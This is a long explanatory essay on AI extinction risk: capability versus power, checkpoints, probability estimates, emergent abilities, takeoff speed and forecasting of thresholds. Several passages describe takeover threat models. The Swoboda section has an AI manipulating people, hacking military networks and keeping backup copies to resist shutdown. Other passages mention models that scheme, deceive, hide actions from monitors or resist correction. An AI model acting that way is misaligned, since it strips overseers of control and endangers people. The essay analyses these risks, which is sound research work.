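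Definitions don't explain the whole disagreement. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told CNN that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying." They and Vermeer are talking about the same outcome but disagree about how hard it would be to cause.

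### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a general reason to think it would be hard. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning how far it can change its surroundings. A system gets power from money, machinery, legal authority and permission to act. People can withhold these from a very capable system or give them to a mediocre one.

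The same distinction explains why expert-level test scores may have little practical effect. AI can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out in a set of slides that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, summarizes the process he and Kapoor describe: a new model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slow, which gives institutions time to respond.

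*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't show AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Slow adoption is also weak protection against deliberate misuse, because a criminal with access to a new model, unlike a hospital, doesn't have to satisfy regulators before using it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a narrow capability can matter a great deal if it operates through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision. The distinction is more convincing for extinction, which would take factories, accomplices and years of work, than for a single cyberattack.

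In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argue that even an AI with great freedom to act might not be able to turn skill into power. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering and hacking, which they consider short-term tasks because someone can judge each piece of work on its own merits. But the outcome of running a country or a conspiracy depends on large numbers of unpredictable people over many years, and they argue that beyond some point a better mind can predict it no better than a simple rule of thumb can. Similarly, complex weather models are far better than simple ones a few days ahead, but their advantage fades as the forecast gets longer.

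Barak and Edelman's evidence about people comes from Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned roughly three times as much. They argue that if the ability to process information decided who could lead, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

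Barak and Edelman also argue that long-range skill is hard to train. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. It will finish a ten-step task about 60% of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 0.6% of the time, so it will rarely get a reward to learn from. This argument has held up less well than their others. They wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, had succeeded mainly in games, but developers now use it to train agents for long software jobs. Still, a system working on software can easily try again, and a computer can check the result, while neither is true of a secret plan to overthrow governments.

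The Swedish figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only the human range and cannot show what a mind far outside it would gain from strategy. One reader of the essay added that an AI would need to find only one strategy that worked. It could also choose a plan that required little foresight. For example, releasing a self-spreading pathogen does not require predicting who will infect whom.

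The argument depends most on whether defenders have AI tools as good as the attacker's. Barak and Edelman compare a scheming AI with people who have powerful short-term AI of their own, such as tools that find and repair software flaws. Superhuman hacking skill loses much of its advantage against people with equally good tools, but the comparison no longer holds if one group has a much better model than everyone else. The hacking models of 2026 have begun to test the assumption that defenders will keep up.

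### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues take the idea that power depends on human choices and apply it to extinction. They start by noting that one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting or overconsuming it, or changing the environment they share. They argue that intelligence is not the deciding factor, since the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped wipe out many animals more intelligent than plants.

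They find that current AI cannot take any of these routes. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and data centers. An AI that killed them would cut off its own supplies unless machines had already taken over mining, shipping, power generation and chip manufacture. An AI could kill large numbers of people with weapons of mass destruction only if somebody gave it control of them. Each of these developments is a checkpoint at which people could notice the danger and stop.

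Swoboda and colleagues turn this into a formal argument and reject it. They say a superintelligence could pass the later checkpoints without permission. It might make money in financial markets, manipulate people, hack into military networks and keep backup copies of itself in case someone tried to switch it off. They consider the earliest checkpoint, deciding not to build such a system, more promising. But it works only if developers recognize a dangerous model in advance and agree to stop, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause an open letter called for in 2023.

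The argument that the later checkpoints would fail assumes a system that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field, including persuasion and planning. It therefore gives little support to the claim that superhuman ability in one field is enough. A model that was superhuman only at biology could not trade, manipulate and hack its way past the later checkpoints, so they remain useful against a narrow model. The objection to the earliest checkpoint applies to both narrow and general models, because people can miss a dangerous skill in either kind of model or decide to sell the model anyway.

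### Khlaaf's demand for claims that can fail

Khlaaf objects mainly to the way people argue that AI could cause extinction. She told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they resemble religious arguments. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, wants policy to rest on a "chain of physical evidence." He observes that chemical weapons are rare even though information about them is public, and he credits laws and supply chain controls.

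Soares thinks the details don't matter. He argues that an AI that could improve itself without human help would find methods nobody can imagine, and would not need to take existing weapons because it could "start from almost nothing" and make better ones. This may be true, but, as Khlaaf complains, no list of obstacles could count against it. It also no longer supports the claim that superhuman ability in one field is enough, because such an AI would be superhuman in far more than one.

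RAND made its hypothesis easier to test than that, and the overheating scenario came close to refuting it. But the word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis somewhat harder to refute, because a scenario that only might lead to extinction is not enough. The team could not rule out extinction by pandemic, for example, but that uncertain possibility did not refute the hypothesis.

Testing a full extinction claim may be very difficult for either side. *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?* (2024) examines the argument that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would wipe out humanity, and identifies which properties a model of the world would need to be informative about that argument. The individual steps are easier to study. Researchers can measure how well an AI model persuades people, whether it can hide its actions from a monitor, and how long a robotic factory runs without repair.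 Failure at a step that every route to extinction requires would count against the claim, but success at one step would not show that the others are possible.

### Four causes or one

How much reassurance the four conditions offer depends on whether they are likely to come about together. Suppose that each has a 30% chance of holding by some future date, a figure chosen only for illustration. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is:

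0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%

If one underlying ability produces all four capabilities, an AI has either all of them or none, and the chance approaches 30%. Between these extremes, the chance depends on how many separate causes the capabilities have.

| Separate causes behind the four conditions | Chance that all four hold |
|---|---|
| Four | 0.8% |
| Three | 2.7% |
| Two | 9% |
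| One | 30% |

Even a modest doubt about independence raises the overall chance. Someone who is 80% confident that the four conditions have separate causes, and 20% confident that they share one, should put the overall chance at about 6.6%, nearly all of it from the shared-cause case. These figures are not forecasts of extinction, because an AI that met all four conditions might still fail to cause it, and another route to extinction might not require all four.

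The number of steps an author chooses can also affect the estimate. The philosopher Hawthorne and his co-authors analyze an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Giving each premise a 30% probability yields 9%. The result is as high as 9% because "extremely powerful" covers most of RAND's list. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses the dangers of both long and short lists. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so a long list lowers the total, while a short one can hide how many things must go wrong. Carlsmith's own estimate for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was above 10%.

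Arguments in this debate usually have enough steps for disagreements about each step to compound. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, found a median of five premises per argument, and 76% of conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. If two people assigned 80% and 30% to each of five independent premises, they would put the chance that all five are true at 33% and 0.2%.

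Some steps are also alternatives. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) counts both extinction and permanent disempowerment as doom, and calculates the probability as:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance of transformative AI and p₂ the chance that it takes over. Doom follows if the AI is badly aligned with human interests (p₃), or if it is well aligned but resists correction (p₄). If each probability is 30%, the chance of doom is 4.6%, compared with 0.8% if doom required all four conditions.

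The evidence suggests that the four conditions on RAND's list are only partly linked. The mental abilities seem to develop together, since one general-purpose model can already write code, plan a task and persuade a reader. Vermeer himself notes that developers are trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed systems capable of scheming and deception. The conditions that depend on physical equipment are further behind. Richards and colleagues argue that robotics advances more slowly than software, which anyone can copy almost instantly. Tesla has repeatedly missed its announced dates for the Optimus robot, which Soares cites as a possible route to self-reproducing machines. Control of factories and survival without human upkeep both depend on physical equipment, so they may well arrive together, but later than the mental abilities.

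On this view, a system would also need the aim of causing extinction, which is separate from its abilities. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes hypothetical superhuman systems that try to make Walmart profitable without any drive to control the universe. They plan and forecast as a good manager would, and never look for the strange, extreme strategies that would serve the goal even better. Greater skill alone would not give such a system the aim of extinction. But if many people had access to a capable model, one of them might give it that aim.

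That suggests about three causes: general mental ability, automated industry and the aim of causing extinction. In the illustration, three causes give a 2.7% chance, or up to 9% if someone was certain to supply the aim. Permanent loss of control looks easier to bring about, because it would not require automated industry if people stayed alive to run the machines. It would mostly require planning, persuasion and concealment, which are the abilities most likely to arrive together in a general-purpose model.

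## The view that apparent jumps come from the measurement

If existential-scale harm requires several capabilities, a sudden jump in one is a useful warning, provided the jump is real. Some researchers think many of the best-known jumps came from how people scored the tests. That argument began as a reply to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases where language models seemed to gain an ability all at once. They defined an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models," and argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

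One of their examples was a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, even as the computation used to train them grew by several orders of magnitude. The version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) scored far above these. Google's LaMDA showed the same jump at 68 billion parameters.

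These models are long obsolete, but the pattern was alarming because a dangerous ability might arrive just as abruptly. It also suggested that a model's failure at a task is weak evidence that a larger model will fail too. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design, but Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same basic design and about three times as many parameters.

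### How smooth improvement becomes a cliff

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the models had been improving smoothly. The arithmetic test gave a point only if every digit of the answer was right, so a model that got most of the digits right scored about the same as one that got none.

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, the chance of getting three right is p × p × p, and so on:

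P(all n steps right) = p^n

Barak and Edelman used the same formula to argue that training models on long tasks is hard. The formula also explains how steady progress can look like a jump.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 8 steps | Chance of completing 32 steps | Average number of errors in 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 0.08% | 6.4 |
| 90% | 43% | 3.4% | 3.2 |
| 95% | 66% | 19.4% | 1.6 |
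| 99% | 92% | 72.5% | 0.32 |

As the success rate per step improves, the average number of errors falls in direct proportion, but the chance of completing all 32 steps stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Raising the rate from 80% to 81% adds about 0.04 percentage points to that chance, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 20.

To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that a model's prediction error on each token falls smoothly as the model grows. For a model with N parameters and an answer L tokens long, this gives:

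p = exp(−(N/c)^α) and accuracy ≈ p^L

The constants c and α depend on the family of models, and α is negative, so p climbs steadily toward 1. The formula is smooth, but for long answers the accuracy curve looks much like the published examples of emergence. The match is only approximate because real errors are not independent, as the paper concedes.

A small test can also miss rare successes. A model with an 80% success rate per step would complete the 32-step task about eight times in 10,000 attempts. A test with 100 such questions would have a more than 90% chance of recording no successes, and people might well conclude that the model lacked the ability. The first model recorded as succeeding may only be the first to succeed often enough for a small test to detect.

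Wei and colleagues had already noticed that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual gains. They called this "at best an incomplete explanation," because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where the model had no chain of steps to complete. But multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets the mark only if it assigns the correct option the highest probability. If its probability for the correct option rises from 30% to 36% while its probability for the most likely wrong option falls from 35% to 33%, the mark goes from 0 to 1.

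### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer's team first rescored GPT-3's arithmetic. They gave four versions of the model, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Under all-or-nothing scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When the team scored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly. They also wrote many more questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance.

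For models they could not query, they used published results from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Two of them, multiple-choice marks and exact matching of the answer, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, so that share is not simply a result of other metrics being rarely used. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests also disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the right answer.

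Chance may explain some of the remaining cases. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten families of models, and anyone who searches that many combinations will find a few odd curves. (The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million, though its own figures multiply to about 88,000.)

Finally, the team set out to create jumps in image processing, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs improved smoothly with size when judged by their average error. When the team instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed the same effect when they had to get every character in a sequence right.

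The image experiments prove that scoring alone can produce an apparent jump, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model. The arithmetic results are better evidence that scoring produced jumps in language models, but they cover only two tasks and four sizes of one model. The paper limits its conclusion in the same way, describing the earlier reports of emergence as a likely mirage but explicitly not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

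### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some jumps remain even when researchers change the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate points in their training on two large multiple-choice exams, the English MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. Scores began to rise only after the models' error in predicting text (the pre-training loss) had fallen below a certain level. The same turning point appeared in accuracy, in the probability assigned to the correct answer and in the Brier score, the metric that had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps.

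The two results do not directly contradict each other, because one plots performance against the size of the model and the other against its loss. Developers can predict a model's loss quite well before they train it, so they could foresee a jump in performance if they knew the loss at which it happens. But they learn that loss only after some model has passed it.

Some tasks may also be impossible for models below a certain size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers, and changing the metric cannot remove that threshold. The problem is artificial, though, and many practical skills allow partial or clumsy solutions that a smaller model could find. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*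 (2025) also reports abrupt changes, in continuous measurements taken inside small models.

Luck in training complicates this view. Two training runs can use the same data and model size but start from different random numbers. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random starts to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

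The split remained when the team used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it. They found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers in 80 different random ways and retrained it on news mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 models scored near zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored around the level of guessing or better. A model three times as large reached that level reliably with only 10%.

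On this account, both sides are partly right. The jump from one model to the next is real, because an individual model either has the skill or lacks it, but the odds of acquiring the skill change smoothly. Single runs can also make the size a model needs look larger than it is. In the addition experiment, some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did.

This complicates safety testing. Training a large model many times is too expensive, so developers usually train only one at each size. If that model lacks a dangerous skill, another model of the same size might still have learned it. It is uncertain how far this applies to today's largest models, because the experiments used small ones, and much of the difference between the two groups on MMLU came from whether a model had learned to answer in the required format.

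*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how sudden emergence is. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out that capability keeps improving whichever side is right, and describe the overall trend as "steady rather than sudden." Steady progress can still be very fast. They report that the best score on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026.

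### A slightly worse version first

A more general argument for expecting continuity does not depend on test scores. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying to build a very powerful AI, somebody will therefore build a slightly less powerful one first. That system would transform the economy and military power before the more powerful one arrived.

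Christiano turned this into a prediction that world economic output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, but doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown in recent decades. Even this gradual change could leave governments only a few years to respond.

Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours but nothing close to a third of our technology. Christiano considered this evidence from human evolution the best argument for a sudden jump, but still thought it weak. Evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, so technological ability could rise quickly as a side effect once it began to appear. AI developers, by contrast, aim directly at usefulness and will not leave an easy improvement unused for long.

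The argument is more persuasive about whether a slightly worse version would exist than about what effects it would have. A system with a 95% success rate per step is only slightly worse than one with 99%, but on a 32-step task it succeeds about a quarter as often. People may also fail to recognize the weaker system as a warning, or the better one may follow within weeks.

### Jumps in older technologies

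*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examined how often technology has jumped and measured the jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. If a technology had been improving by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly put a technology more than a century ahead of its trend. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. At least one such jump appeared in 32% of the trends. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat 32% as a loose upper bound for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an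 independent count, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. If only a third of those met AI Impacts' stricter standard, the figure would be 8%.

Large jumps are therefore uncommon but not extremely rare. The two AI trends in the study had none. The rating of the best chess program never moved more than ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system that many people remember as a breakthrough, was not more than ten years ahead of its trend either, although the researchers had only two years of earlier contest results for comparison. Two trends are too few to establish that AI progress is unusually smooth.

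Some of the jumps came from gradual progress that the chosen metric did not capture. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that early airplanes kept getting faster but could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, so their progress did not affect the record for crossing it. When their range became long enough in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liners. Someone tracking both the speed and range of airplanes could have seen the jump coming.

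Discontinuities were also more common in features of a product, such as its size or height, which averaged 4.6 per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other metrics. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high when the previous record was around one mile, but it was a poor weapon because it carried a small payload and was only accurate enough to hit a city. A benchmark score is probably more like the height a shell reaches than the value of a weapon, so jumps in scores may well be more common than jumps in usefulness.

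One of Grace's observations is a reason not to dismiss jumps too quickly. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a discontinuity. She offers this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump above the trend is some evidence of a change in the rate of progress.

### Which metric is the right one

A metric is not wrong just because it is the only one that shows a jump. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, when the fastest ships took more than a week. This was an enormous jump for short messages, but anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Both measurements are correct, and which one mattered depended on how long people's messages were.

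Nuclear weapons show that the smoother metric can mislead. Weight for weight, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power over about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were cheaper for the same explosive power, so someone tracking only cost might have seen nothing remarkable in 1945, when a single bomb became able to destroy a city.

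Schaeffer's team disputed the claim that nobody could predict the jumps. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out, they never claimed that people should stop using all-or-nothing metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it improves smoothly on a finer scale. The finer scale is more useful for forecasting because it shows progress earlier. But an attack that fails at its last step may do no harm, so the all-or-nothing score can be the one that matters for judging harm.

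Even a good continuous metric may not be enough to predict when models will become dangerous. Wei and colleagues checked the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it was already improving in small models that still scored near chance. But they could not use it to predict the size at which scores would rise sharply. The p^n formula has the same limitation. A developer who knows that a model's success rate per step has reached 95% cannot say how likely a whole attack is to succeed without also knowing how many steps it takes and how often the model can recover from a mistake.

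## The view that smooth progress still crosses real thresholds

Someone can accept that a model's underlying skill improves smoothly and still expect the consequences to arrive suddenly. People who hold this view think all-or-nothing metrics are often the right ones, because partial success can be worthless, just as a bridge that spans 95% of a river carries no traffic. They also argue that a small gain in reliability can make human checking unnecessary, and that some learning inside models really is abrupt.

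### Tasks that pay only when finished

Jason Wei, who led the paper that started the argument over emergence, defends all-or-nothing scoring in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argues that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, so answers of 37 and −2.591 are both useless, even though 37 is closer.

Wei adds that partial credit does not smooth out every jump. When models had to rewrite text in the phonetic alphabet, even their prediction error changed abruptly with model size. On some other tasks, scores fell across several model sizes before rising sharply.

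The bridge is a poor model for much of the economy, though. *Beware unfinished bridges* contrasts it with a network of bicycle lanes. Half a bridge is useless, but an incomplete network still helps many cyclists, who will walk their bikes for a block to join two stretches of path. Each person has a threshold for when a trip becomes worthwhile, but across thousands of people and journeys, the total benefit grows almost smoothly as lanes are added.

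The total change is more sudden when the thresholds are closer together. Suppose a model could take over 1,000 kinds of job, each once its success rate is high enough. If the required rates are spread evenly from 50% to 99%, the model can take over about 20 more kinds of job with each percentage point it gains. If they all lie between 94% and 96%, it can take over all 1,000 by improving from 94% to 96%. Digital cameras were closer to the second case. According to *Gradually, then Suddenly*, they stayed a niche product until their resolution roughly matched a typical Polaroid's.

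Harm from crime would probably rise gradually as AI improves, because some targets are better defended than others and the weakest should fall first. But extinction could happen only once, so there is no average over many cases that could rise smoothly. An all-or-nothing metric is therefore right for extinction, though smaller, earlier harms might still increase gradually.

### When checking stops paying

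Suppose a model reports possible flaws in software and a person checks each report. If a fraction q of the reports are correct, the person has to check 1/q reports on average to find one real flaw.

| Share of reports that are true | Checks per real flaw |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 1.25 |
| 90% | 1.11 |
| 95% | 1.05 |

If the share of true reports rises from 20% to 90%, the same team can confirm four and a half times as many flaws. Most of the saving in checks comes early. Going from 20% to 50% saves three checks per flaw, while going from 90% to 95% saves about one-twentieth of a check.

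A threshold appears when people stop checking altogether. Let a check cost c and let acting on a false report cost L. Skipping the check saves c and loses (1 − q)L on average, so it pays when:

q > 1 − c/L

If a check takes an hour and acting on a false report wastes 20 hours, the threshold is 95% accuracy. It makes sense to check every report at 94% and none at 96%. The average time spent per report falls only from an hour of checking to 48 minutes wasted on false reports, but people can use more reports because the number no longer depends on how many hours they have for checking.

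Real figures exist near both ends of the table. Anthropic reports that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, assessed 1,752 suspected flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. They found that 90.6% were genuine, or 1.1 checks per real flaw, and that 62.4% were in fact high or critical, or 1.6 checks per flaw that serious. The team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, confirms about 15–16% of the security reports it receives as vulnerabilities, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), which is more than six checks per vulnerability. The curl reports come from all kinds of senders, so the gap does not measure how much any one model has improved.

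Even at 90%, people have remained the bottleneck. The security firm VulnCheck calculated that five months into Anthropic's Project Glasswing, only 9.8% of the findings had reached the software's maintainers. Anthropic itself calls human review the rate-limiting step. Willison (2026) quotes Daniel Stenberg of the curl team, who says that reports are much better than before but arrive four to five times as often as in 2024. If about the same share are genuine as in 2024, the team has four to five times as many real flaws to fix.

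Better reliability has therefore moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to reviewing and repairing them. Attackers might gain more from the same improvement, since they have nothing to repair and can often use a program to test whether an attack works.

### Sudden learning during training

The clearest evidence of abrupt learning comes from researchers who save copies of a model throughout its training and examine their internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. One of its main examples is the induction head, a component that helps a model continue a pattern it has already seen. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model looks back to the first A B and predicts C.

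Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads formed during a short stretch of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. They compared a model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th, which shows how much the extra context helps. This measure changed abruptly, while the model's overall error showed only a small bump. They then altered the design so that a single layer could do what normally takes two. One-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier, which is good evidence that induction heads caused the jump.

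A second example is grokking, in which a model suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The networks soon got every training example right but did little better than chance on new ones. After a long plateau, their scores on new examples rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues later worked out the method such networks had learned, which uses trigonometry, and traced it back through training. The method had developed gradually throughout the plateau, and the score jumped when it took over from memorisation.

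The quantisation model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, explains how a smooth curve could be the sum of many sudden gains. It treats an AI system's ability as a large number of separate units, each of which the system may gain all at once. Some units are useful far more often than others, so the system gains them at different times.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model learns skills in order of how often text calls for them, and that the kth skill accounts for 0.61/k² of its initial error. The error left after n skills is then:

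remaining error ≈ 0.61/n

After 10 skills about 6% of the error remains, after 20 about 3%, and after 100 about 0.6%. The curve looks smooth even though the model learned each skill all at once. Learning the hundredth skill lowers the total error by only 0.006 percentage points, so if that skill were dangerous, nobody watching the overall error would notice it.

Barez and colleagues also argue that a smooth error curve is not evidence that no transitions occurred. A large transition can appear as a bump in the model's overall error, but most are too small to show up. Testing a specific ability on every copy of the model saved during training works better, but only if someone has thought to test that ability. A newer method called POLCA groups training examples by when the model's error on them falls, and it can reveal sudden learning that no existing metric covers.

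It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest models. Researchers have seen grokking almost entirely in small, closed problems, and nobody has shown that its numerical patterns carry over to training large language models. Gradual changes can also combine into an abrupt one, as in some controlled experiments where many attention heads (induction heads are one type) developed slowly and produced a sharp transition only together.

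A jump during training also differs from a jump between releases. Users never see partly trained models, so they see a sudden change only if one model finishes training before the jump and its successor finishes after it.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano

Abrupt learning would matter most if it affected general problem-solving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long thought it might. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he accepted Christiano's premise that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI will come first, but denied that the weaker version's effects must be nearly as large.

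Yudkowsky's main example is that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for technology, which Yudkowsky thought missed what the comparison shows. Building a nuclear plant takes mastery of fields such as physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and natural selection trained our ancestors in none of them. It selected for skills such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting brain could also learn these other fields. Evolution changes only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have made many fields learnable at once.

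Yudkowsky's other example is a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, a population of 1,000 will almost certainly have died out after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, the same 1,000 neutrons become about 22 million. The second factor is only 0.2% higher, and the physics of each collision is the same. Yudkowsky expects AI that improves AI to behave like this, with little visible effect until each improvement produces more than one further improvement.

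The ape comparison shows that a small change in design can produce a large gain in generality, but not that AI developers will find such a change before less general systems have transformed the economy. Yudkowsky conceded that neural networks trained in the usual way might improve somewhat more gradually than evolution did. The years since then fit Christiano's picture better in one respect, because useful intermediate systems evidently exist. Models now complete some freelance projects while still failing at tasks most people find simple.

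Other researchers have moved only a little towards Yudkowsky's view, or not at all. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* critically examines Christiano's answer to the ape comparison but shifts only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds none of the arguments for a large jump convincing but treats the question as open.

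### A threshold in breadth

Yudkowsky's threshold is one of general ability, so his argument lends little support to the claim that superhuman skill in a single field is enough. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, defines the systems they fear. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a page on that site, describes a superhuman AI as having the "spark of generality" that separates people from chimpanzees and as clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems, though the best humans might still beat it at a few tasks. The page describes Deep Blue, by contrast, as "clearly quite narrow."

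MIRI's *The Problem* uses the chess program Stockfish to make a similar distinction. Stockfish plays to win and adapts to its opponent's moves, but only on a chessboard. MIRI expects the extinction threat to come from AI that automates "all key aspects of human intelligence" and can therefore act in the wider world as well as Stockfish plays chess. This does not rule out harm from narrower systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares also think that an AI only somewhat better than people overall could be enough to cause extinction.

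On this view, a jump in one field could still matter a great deal. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* suggests that our ancestors may have needed several abilities to be "good enough" before the combination worked. An AI might lack only one such ability, for example long-term memory, and improving it would then have a disproportionately large effect. The same could happen if an AI had met all but one of the conditions RAND's researchers set for extinction, though in both cases the last ability would be decisive only because the others were already there.

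Their overall argument does not depend on a jump. They think one is fairly likely but would expect the same outcome if AI surpassed people slowly. A threshold affects how long people can safely wait.

### Whether anyone sees the threshold coming

The best answer to all these arguments is that thresholds usually have visible precursors. Anyone who knows the width of a river can measure an unfinished bridge and estimate when it will open. Similarly, before a model can finish a long task, testers can count how many steps it completes.

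Some forecasts of this kind already work for AI. Barez and colleagues describe a method that Snell and colleagues developed in 2024. Training a small model further on a task makes the ability to do it appear earlier, and how much earlier depends on the amount of extra data. Snell's team used this pattern to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. Jones and colleagues used a small sample of queries to estimate how often a model would do something rare and harmful across up to a thousand times as many queries.

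A factor of four is useful but not large. A developer that doubled its computation with each model could forecast two models ahead, while one that increased it tenfold could not forecast even the next. Wei writes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, but that other abilities are unpredictable even from models trained with half as much.

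Forecasts also fail when nobody knows what to measure or where the threshold lies. As *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out, researchers found the smooth metrics that explained earlier jumps only after seeing the jumps, and it is harder to devise such a metric in advance for something as complicated as planning a biological attack. Similarly, researchers found nearly all the known precursors inside models by studying a finished mechanism and then searching older copies of the model for traces of it. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint that nobody knows which change gave humans general intelligence.

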